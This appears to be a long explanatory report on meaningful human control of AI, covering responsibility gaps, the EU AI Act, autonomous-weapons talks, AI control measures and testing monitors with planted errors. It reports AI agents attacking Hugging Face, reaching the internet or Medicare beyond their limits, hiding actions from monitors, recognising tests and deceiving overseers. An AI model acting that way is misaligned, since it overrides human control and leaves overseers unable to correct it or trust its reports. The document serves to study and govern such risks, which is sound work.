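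Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", probably in part because it left so much open. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that nobody had a detailed theory of it, so lawmakers and engineers did not know what to require or build. They also explain why having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. The person may have influence over only the less important parts of what happens, lack the information to use that influence well, be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do.

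A government cannot solve this by declaring someone responsible. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting a person who lacked these would be unfair, and courts might refuse.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that people normally blame a machine's operator for misusing it or its manufacturer for building it badly, because one or the other could have predicted what it would do. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Samuel's checkers program, which soon outplayed him, was a harmless early example.

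The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it. The programmers can say they warned the air force about possible mistakes and could not foresee this one. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that the rules of just war require someone to be answerable for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

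Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists, or that it matters. In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that the main question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for example by exposing civilians to less danger than human soldiers would. This is a serious objection, since it would be odd to prefer a more dangerous weapon because its mistakes are easier to blame on someone. But a weapon stays safe only if people look for its errors and correct them, and they have less reason to do so if nobody has to answer for them.

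The law can narrow the gap too. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if the company did nothing wrong. This compensates victims without finding anyone guilty, so it suits car accidents better than war crimes.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow their idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued, roughly, that people control an action only if whatever produces it can respond to reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction has good reasons to stop but cannot act on them, and so is not in control. This kind of control does not require freedom from outside causes, so putting a machine between a decision and its effects does not automatically remove anyone's responsibility.

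They propose two conditions, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control:

- Tracking: The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and knows that they are responsible for what it does.

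Tracking depends on how a system would behave if circumstances were different. Suppose an army wants its weapon to spare ambulances. A weapon that has never hit an ambulance may never have encountered one. It tracks the army's reason only if it would hold its fire if an ambulance appeared.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A pacemaker adjusts a patient's heartbeat thousands of times a day with nobody watching. It can still be under meaningful control if it responds to what the patient's body needs, and if a cardiologist who understands it takes responsibility for its settings. Some writers on autonomous weapons also insist that an operator decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

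### A car that gives too little warning

Imagine a car that steers itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while its driver supervises. The software recognises a stopped lorry only when it is 45 metres away, and then sounds an alarm. The driver has 1.5 seconds to respond. If the driver needs 3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car hits the lorry.

The car fails the tracking condition because it did not respond in time to the driver's reason to brake, which was to get home alive, or to the relevant fact that a lorry was there. The driver was part of the system but could not make up for the software's failure.

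Tracing is more complicated. The driver may have agreed to supervise and may know the car's general limits, but could not have prevented this crash after the alarm. The crash is easier to trace to an engineer who knew that drivers need 3 seconds and approved a 1.5-second warning. If the engineer assumed that drivers would always be watching the road, and the driver assumed that the car would give enough warning, perhaps neither understood the system well enough. In that case the tracing condition also fails, leaving a responsibility gap.

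In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept misclassifying her and did not sound an alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, but they faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

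The driver neglected her job. But Uber had given her the kind of job that people do badly, watching for a rare event in a system that usually works. The company was much better placed than she was to know this, so tracing also points to people at Uber.

### Whose reasons count

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp objects that "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A driver might tell the car to take the next exit because she thinks it is the quickest way home, unaware that the bridge beyond it has collapsed. Her motivating reason favours the exit, but her normative reasons favour driving on.

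Several researchers who developed the theory further wrote as if a system should track people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that it should track normative reasons, because the account of responsibility behind the theory is about those. For example, someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time but can't act on the good reasons for stopping.

This leads to a second difficulty, because many moral theories, including most forms of consequentialism, hold that everyone ultimately has the same reasons, for instance to bring about the best outcome. A car that tracked the driver's reasons would then also track the manufacturer's and any passer-by's, so tracking could not help show which of them was responsible. Tracking can help only if some reasons belong to particular people, as a parent's special reason to protect their own child seems to. Veluwenkamp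 concludes that anyone who accepts the account has to reject those moral theories.

This is a drawback for a theory that is supposed to guide engineers whatever their moral views. However, tracing can identify the responsible people without tracking, and tracking would still be useful as a test of whether the system behaves well.

Normative reasons create a more practical problem when the system is an AI. If the car refuses the exit because it has detected the collapsed bridge, the driver will probably be grateful. An AI system that overruled people whenever it assessed the reasons better than they did would also track normative reasons, perhaps perfectly. But those people could no longer determine what the system did, so they would not control it even though it behaved well.

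### From conditions to design

In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for. The table applies them to the supervised car.

| Property | How the car could have it |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit range of morally acceptable situations and stays within it | The car drives itself only on motorways in good visibility |
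| People and machine have accurate and compatible pictures of each other and the situation | A display shows what the car has detected, and a camera checks whether the driver is watching |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The manufacturer answers for a crash that leaves the driver no time to react |
| The machine's actions have clear links to people who know they are responsible | Records show who approved the 1.5-second warning |

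Companies have most reason to resist the third property, because it can move the blame from a user to the company. It also gives them an incentive to provide longer warnings.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about the individual overseer. They concluded that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough influence over the system and its effects to make a difference (causal power), suitable knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the ability to decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), and aims that suit the role (fitting intentions). Exhaustion, for example, can undermine self-control. The first three conditions are roughly what makes a person morally responsible. The fourth is needed because a saboteur can be fully responsible for what they do and still be a terrible overseer.

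The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue before the attack on Hugging Face had causal power but only partial epistemic access, since they apparently did not know how dangerous the agents' message board was. A better off switch would not have helped them. Similarly, better explanations would do little for a reviewer whose bonus depends on approving work quickly.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

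Suppose an AI system runs a national electricity grid better than any engineer could. It makes thousands of decisions a minute, for reasons nobody can fully follow. It works well for five years, then one night it cuts power to a region with several hospitals, and patients die.

Before the blackout, the overseers could not tell whether the system was tracking the right reasons or had behaved well only in the conditions that had come up so far. Tracking depends on how the system would behave in situations that haven't arisen, and they could test only a sample of those. If the system recognised the tests, even those results might have misled them.

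A defender of the account can reply that whether a system is under control, like whether a bridge is safe, does not depend on what anyone believes. That is correct, but people have to decide whether to use the system before they know whether it is under control. A better reply is that the tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do. If nobody does, the grid was never under meaningful human control, even in the five good years. On this reading, the account clearly implies that people should restrict the system or not use it. Anyone who values five years of cheap and reliable electricity may find that too strict.

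Tracing may lead investigators to a director who approved the system, understood its general abilities and accepted responsibility for it, but could not have predicted or prevented the blackout. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and protect everyone else from it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

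One reply is that the director is responsible for an earlier choice. People blame a drunk driver even if he couldn't brake in time, because he chose to drink and then drive. The director likewise chose to rely on a system that nobody could check. This argument is persuasive if she knew the risk and could have refused. It is weaker if the developer misled her about the system, or if every other grid had already adopted it and she would have lost her job for refusing. Even at its strongest, the argument makes her guilty of taking a reckless risk, not of choosing to let patients die.

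Others would assign responsibility in advance. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior officer could volunteer to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. For self-driving cars, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that drivers share responsibility collectively, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. These arrangements give victims someone to turn to, and the officer would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before accepting responsibility. But volunteering gives the officer no more power over the weapon and no better understanding of it, so the system remains as hard to control as before, even though the responsibility gap is formally closed.

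The account is therefore most useful before a company deploys a system. If the company cannot name anyone who meets the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, it can still limit what the system does.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act never uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but Article 14 covers much of the same ground. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for loans. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

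- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

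Most of Article 14's requirements fit the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Being able to override or stop a system is a form of causal power, and being able to understand it and interpret its output is epistemic access. Self-control is covered less, mainly in the point about automation bias. Awareness of that bias is a weak remedy, since the students in the 1999 flying experiment mostly followed wrong advice despite a warning. Article 14 does not directly address an overseer's intentions.

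Whether a system that exceeds its overseers' abilities can comply depends largely on how courts interpret "understand". Almost any system could comply if overseers need only read accurate instructions about its purpose, but the grid system above might never comply if they have to know when it is likely to fail. The stricter reading also helps explain why Gardhouse and colleagues have doubts about applying the Act to agents, since an overseer can hardly know the limits of an agent that keeps receiving new tasks and tools.

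Courts will not settle this soon, because the EU postponed Article 14 shortly before it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

### The autonomous weapons talks

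The AI Act does not cover military uses, so it does not apply to the weapons that gave rise to the term "meaningful human control". Governments discuss those weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a long argument over wording. Some states said that the laws of war require "meaningful human control", while others said that the necessary human involvement depends on the circumstances. For example, a system that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea arguably needs less supervision than a drone over a city. In 2025 most states accepted a compromise from the chair of the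 treaty's expert group, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered it an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States considered it useful guidance on complying with the law.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, several delegations give the phrase as "control and human judgment". If that is the exact wording, "human" describes only the judgement, which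 might let a machine exercise part of the control. Italy said that people can exercise both "directly or indirectly". In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

The experts also agreed on a working description of the weapons. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A state therefore can't exclude a weapon by saying it built the weapon for another purpose.

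Human Rights Watch reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. A commander needs a predictable weapon to know what it will do, and investigators need traceable decisions to connect a death to a person. Without these, the text requires control but omits much of what would make it meaningful. The chair said, however, that the safeguards still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

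The ICRC wanted the report to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such a weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, as in Sparrow's example. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning and a protected object by the afternoon. A weapon programmed in the morning could miss the change, which would be a failure of tracking.

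States then had to decide whether to turn the report into a treaty. The table shows what they and the ICRC wanted before and during the November 2026 Review Conference.

| State or body | Position on the next step |
|---|---|
| United States | More work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice; against binding rules |
| Russia | No new restrictions; human control matters, but each state should choose its form |
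| Israel | Against binding commitments |
| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate that every state accepts |
| India | More structured discussion that does not stigmatise new technology |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that preserves the consensus |
| France and Germany | More work towards an instrument; France was open to negotiations |
| Austria and Brazil | Negotiations straight away, for Brazil on a binding protocol |
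| ICRC | Negotiations in 2027 on a binding treaty |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that talks ran past 4 a.m. States gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate binding rules. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

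After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, states agree on what they are discussing and that some form of human control is needed. But they have not agreed on what that control consists of, and armed forces are already starting to use the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could pursue it outside the convention. Countries negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and the General Assembly does not need consensus. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Singapore's delegation warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out of it. Staying with the convention keeps those states involved, but it also lets them control how quickly the talks move. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument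 should be binding, and a single state will still be able to block it.

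## Restricting a technology to what people can oversee

Most proposals for governing systems that people can't follow try to improve the overseer, with measures ranging from rested reviewers to chains of AI monitors. The alternative is to restrict the system until ordinary overseers can cope with it. This is consistent with Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator with few responses can still succeed if it faces few disturbances.

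### A spending limit

Suppose an AI agent buys advertising for a company and can spend $1,000 a second. It starts buying worthless advertising, and the company takes ten minutes to notice, understand, decide and intervene. The company loses $1,000 × 600 seconds = $600,000. If it had responded twice as fast, it would still have lost $300,000. If it had instead limited the agent to a rate of $5,000 an hour, it would have lost about $833 (5,000 × 10/60) in the same ten minutes, without any improvement in oversight.

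The $833 figure is correct only if the limit is spread evenly over the hour, at about $1.39 a second. If the company instead gives the agent a new $5,000 at the start of each hour, the agent can spend it all in five seconds. A fault that starts just before the hour could then cost $10,000 within ten minutes.

A limit on each agent also does little to protect a company that runs many of them. A thousand limited agents with the same fault would lose about $833,000 in ten minutes, more than the single agent with no limit, so the company needs a limit on the total as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even fairly limited AI systems can be hard to control when people deploy enough of them.

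A limit reduces the rate of harm but may delay detection, because a small loss is easier to overlook. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that an agent had gained access to Australia's Medicare system. An agent wasting $5,000 an hour would waste about $5.3 million in that time.

### Small permitted actions that add up

An agent can do serious harm without breaking a rule, because rules usually apply to single actions and harm can build up over many. A company might require approval for payments above $10,000, for example, and never notice 500 payments of $9,000.

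Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employees by email. The AI searches social media for employees who have posted personal details and writes each of them a persuasive message. A marketing department might ask for the same things, and the model has no information that would distinguish the two requests.

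Checking combinations of permissions would help, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large. An agent with 5 permissions has 10 possible pairs, while one with 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Granting fewer permissions is usually easier than checking every combination.

### Narrow permissions and separate approval

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a person or program only the access its task requires. Bengio and colleagues list it first among ten principles for managing AI agents. It limits how much harm an agent can do before someone stops it, and it leaves overseers less to monitor. It can also help them notice trouble sooner, because an attempt to reach something forbidden is a clear warning.

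Restricting a technology to what people can oversee works only if the barrier containing it works. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, meant to isolate some security tests from the internet but set up the environment incorrectly, so the models reached the internet. In a similar incident at Meta, a model hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester made a configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

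In August 2026, OpenAI described new barriers in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, designed so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet. In September, one of its research models still gained limited internet access through a configuration error. People will keep making such errors, and better models are more likely to find them, so a barrier that contains today's model may not contain its successor.

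Some actions are too harmful to allow even once without a check. If an agent must wait for approval before it deletes a database, the stopping time for that action no longer matters, because nothing happens until a person decides. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against requiring approval for every action because it removes most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer to make actions reversible where possible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month, so that people have fewer actions to approve.

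Separate approval fails when nobody recognises in advance that an action is irreversible. Sending an email looks routine, for example, but the sender cannot take back a trade secret it reveals. Separate approval also fails when the reviewer approves without reading, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done.

### Staged release

A developer can release a system to a few users, see what goes wrong, and then expand. This doesn't shorten the time needed to stop a fault, but it limits the harm done in that time. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week, and the developer needs four weeks to find and fix it. The fault would harm about 4,000 people if the system had 10 million users, but about four if it had 10,000.

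However, a stage can be too small to reveal a fault. With 1,000 users, the chance that the fault harms nobody in four weeks is 0.9999^4000, or about 67%. The developer would then probably conclude that the system was safe and release it to everyone.

Staged release also relies on the system behaving the same way in later stages as in earlier ones, but a model that recognises low-stakes trials might behave differently when the stakes are higher. Staged release also offers no protection during internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

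### Systems that cannot act, and systems that nobody builds

A more drastic restriction is to build AI that answers questions but cannot act. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict while people decided what to do with its answers. Harm could then happen only as fast as people acted on bad advice.

This protection disappears if people follow the advice automatically. A programmer can also easily remove it by writing a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the next command and runs it, which turns the system into an agent. Companies have a reason to do this because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.

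Not building a system prevents the harm it would cause, provided that nobody else builds it. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2025 argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general-purpose systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could limit powerful AI to a few approved developers, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcing such a limit would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

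### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can correct the model or switch it off for everyone. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them to computers with no internet connection. The company doesn't know where the copies are and can't change them, so releasing a safer version doesn't remove the old one.

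Bengio and colleagues warn that the resulting risks spread irreversibly across borders, and that users can remove a published model's safeguards fairly easily. They consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove, presumably because the model never learns the dangerous material. Developers have to filter the data before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

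The same report estimates that published models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, people might be able to download a model with the same ability as early as April. Defenders would have until then to fix the software or tighten the controls that the ability threatens.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and users adapt it. Hugging Face needed a model with published weights to investigate the attack. Manheim and Homewood accept publication when the benefits outweigh the foreseeable misuse, but they expect the developer to make that argument openly.

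Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models partly because relying on a few closed ones would create shared weaknesses, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. They admit that open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice suits open models less well than most policies, because a government that later restricts them cannot recall those already released.

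### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that people can control advanced AI without matching its intelligence. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They would concentrate on keeping a system from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whereas many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable system will gain power and so try to ensure that it has the right goals.

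To keep a technology under human oversight, operators rely on many ordinary safeguards, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, backups for critical parts, and fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, narrow automatic tools handle whatever requires superhuman speed, while people control the plant as a whole.

They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well in less important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone considers letting it run a factory. When these safeguards fail, society has to rely on its resilience, meaning its ability to limit damage and recover. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

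This usefully corrects the idea that overseers must understand everything a system does, but it depends on companies adopting the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces, supported by regulation, will usually make companies do so. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

They acknowledge that social media went differently, because harm there is much harder to trace to a product. AI agents may be closer to social media in this respect. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it, and a company has less to fear from the market if its victims don't know whom to blame.

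The incidents of 2026 seriously tested the theory. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published a response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which concedes that they paid too little attention to risks during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

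The essay also argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues agree that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The essay recommends making companies liable for what their agents do, setting standards for how they manage safety, and spending any extra money on control before alignment (training a model to behave as intended). It does not claim that current methods will be enough for more capable agents.

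The essay's other defence is "continuity", the claim that problems become visible while they are still small. In the known incidents, the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, but agents that hid their tracks well would not be among those incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later review of its records led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. OpenAI seems to have found many of these problems only because it looked for them.

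Deception is a harder problem for the theory. The original essay calls it "a mere engineering problem" and argues that AI also improves detection, especially since developers can examine a model's internal workings. But researchers cannot yet show that a model is honest this way, and OpenAI's newer models reveal less in their chain of thought. If a system can tell which tasks are important, its good behavior on unimportant ones is weak evidence that it can be trusted with the rest.

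Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a sudden break with past trends, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. This exception could be important, since agents already do much of the research at some AI companies.

Another critic, in the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, partly accepts their forecast that the labour market will change slowly, but expects them to be wrong in predicting that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because an AI that could talk its overseers into anything could get around many ordinary safeguards. Experiments in which AI persuades people to give to charity don't settle the question, because people often give willingly.

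### When no available oversight is adequate

Manheim and Homewood are less confident that some combination of safeguards will always be enough. They argue that meaningful oversight is impossible for some systems, and that adding a person to the process doesn't change this. They don't give a single checklist, but their paper contains these warning signs:

- Harm can happen faster than a person can understand it and react.
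- Overseers might not detect a failure, or might detect it too late.
- Nobody can reverse or repair the damage at an acceptable cost.
- Overseers don't understand the system well enough to recognise a failure.
- The system may face situations that its designers did not specify.
- It may create risks that nobody has thought of.

Restrictions can remove some of these signs. If an agent rewrites a hospital's software while doctors are using it, nearly every sign applies, since the effects of a change are hard to foresee and a mistake could harm a patient within minutes. If the agent instead works on a separate copy, engineers can spend a week testing the result and discard it if it fails. They may still not understand every change, but they have time to look for problems before patients are at risk.

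A system can also become harder to oversee without changing. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that is safe because a passenger can take over in heavy rain. That safeguard disappears if the owner uses the car to send children to school. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs someone to notice that it has stopped, and a delivery car may have nobody inside.

Manheim and Homewood want developers to explain which risks their oversight addresses, under what conditions it works and how it can fail, and to let outsiders review the explanation. Otherwise, they say, nobody can distinguish real oversight from "safety-washing". The main weakness of their criteria is the lack of thresholds, which means a developer who wants to release a system can usually argue that its overseers understand it well enough. Manheim and Homewood recognise this problem and say that developers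 should not decide alone what counts as enough.

### What restriction costs

Restrictions can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. In the Swedish mammogram trial, AI support helped radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women. A country that screens a million women a year could miss about 1,000 cancers in that year's screening if it delayed a similar tool by a year. But people can check this kind of software, so an oversight-based rule would probably allow it. The rule would restrict general-purpose agents much more, since much of their value comes from doing many different things quickly.

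Some of the benefits that people fear losing may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Patients would have lost very little by waiting for better tests of this tool.

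Restrictions can also weaken the defence against AI. If developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, people who protect hospitals and power stations lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers can train their own models. And if only a few companies have the best models, fewer outside researchers can study whether those models are safe.

### Pauses and competition

For a company, the main disadvantage of restriction is falling behind its competitors. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

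| Company | What it paused | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research uses of its most advanced models that could run code or reach the internet | After the July attack; resumed case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
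| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |

The pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August. The pauses also gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

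OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready, though. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified this. On 17 November, less than seven weeks after resuming training, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

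OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could run its models about 20% more for the same money. This gives every company a reason to take fewer precautions than it would if all of them had to follow the same rule.

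An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But no company has a significant lead when the race is close, so the promise would not apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

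A pause that applied to everyone would avoid this problem. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same commitment. Neither company promised to slow down by any particular amount.

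Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Leaving the decision to each company keeps the competitive pressure in place, though a company may well be the best judge of its own model.

Governments could remove some of that pressure by making the rules binding. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. President Trump opposed slowing the industry down. On 29 September, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

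## How oversight can be tested and independently checked

When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, outsiders had little way to tell whether its safeguards were good enough. A company that sees no trouble may have good oversight, harmless agents, or monitors that miss things. To tell these apart, someone has to run tests whose answers they already know, and someone without a stake in the result has to check those tests.

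### Planted errors

A simple test is to slip known errors into the work that overseers review and count how many they catch. American airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. If a screener misses one, the software reveals it, so the airport learns its miss rate and the screener gets practice at finding things that rarely appear. The vendor in Anthropic's experiment used the same idea when it replaced permission requests with dangerous commands.

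When an overseer misses a planted problem, the test is more useful if the tester finds out why. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If a reviewer approves a planted theft of data, the log may not have shown where the data was going, or the reviewer may have skipped that line, or read it and mistaken the destination for a company server. More rest might help a reviewer who skips lines, but it wouldn't fix an incomplete log.

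The test also needs harmless cases, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

To learn how many real errors got through, people have to search work that the overseers have already passed, because planted errors don't show this. Two people who search the same records separately can also estimate how many they both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 harmful actions, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's 40, so the second person probably found about half of all the harmful actions. That suggests a total of 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10. But if both people tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, many more than 10 remain.

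### What a clean record proves

A monitor that catches all 300 planted errors may still miss some real ones. If it misses a share *p* of errors and the trials are independent, its chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%

A monitor with a miss rate above about 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three.

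| Independent trials with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single miss in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on the number of harmful actions. Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 21,000 agent decisions in August 2026. If all of those were harmful and the monitor missed 1% of harmful actions, about 215 got past it. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, only about two would have. But few companies will write the 30,000 different planted errors needed to demonstrate that rate, and reusing the same errors doesn't help. If a tester uses 30 copies each of ten errors, and the monitor either always catches a given error or always misses it, the test has only ten independent trials. Even if the monitor catches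 every error, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%.

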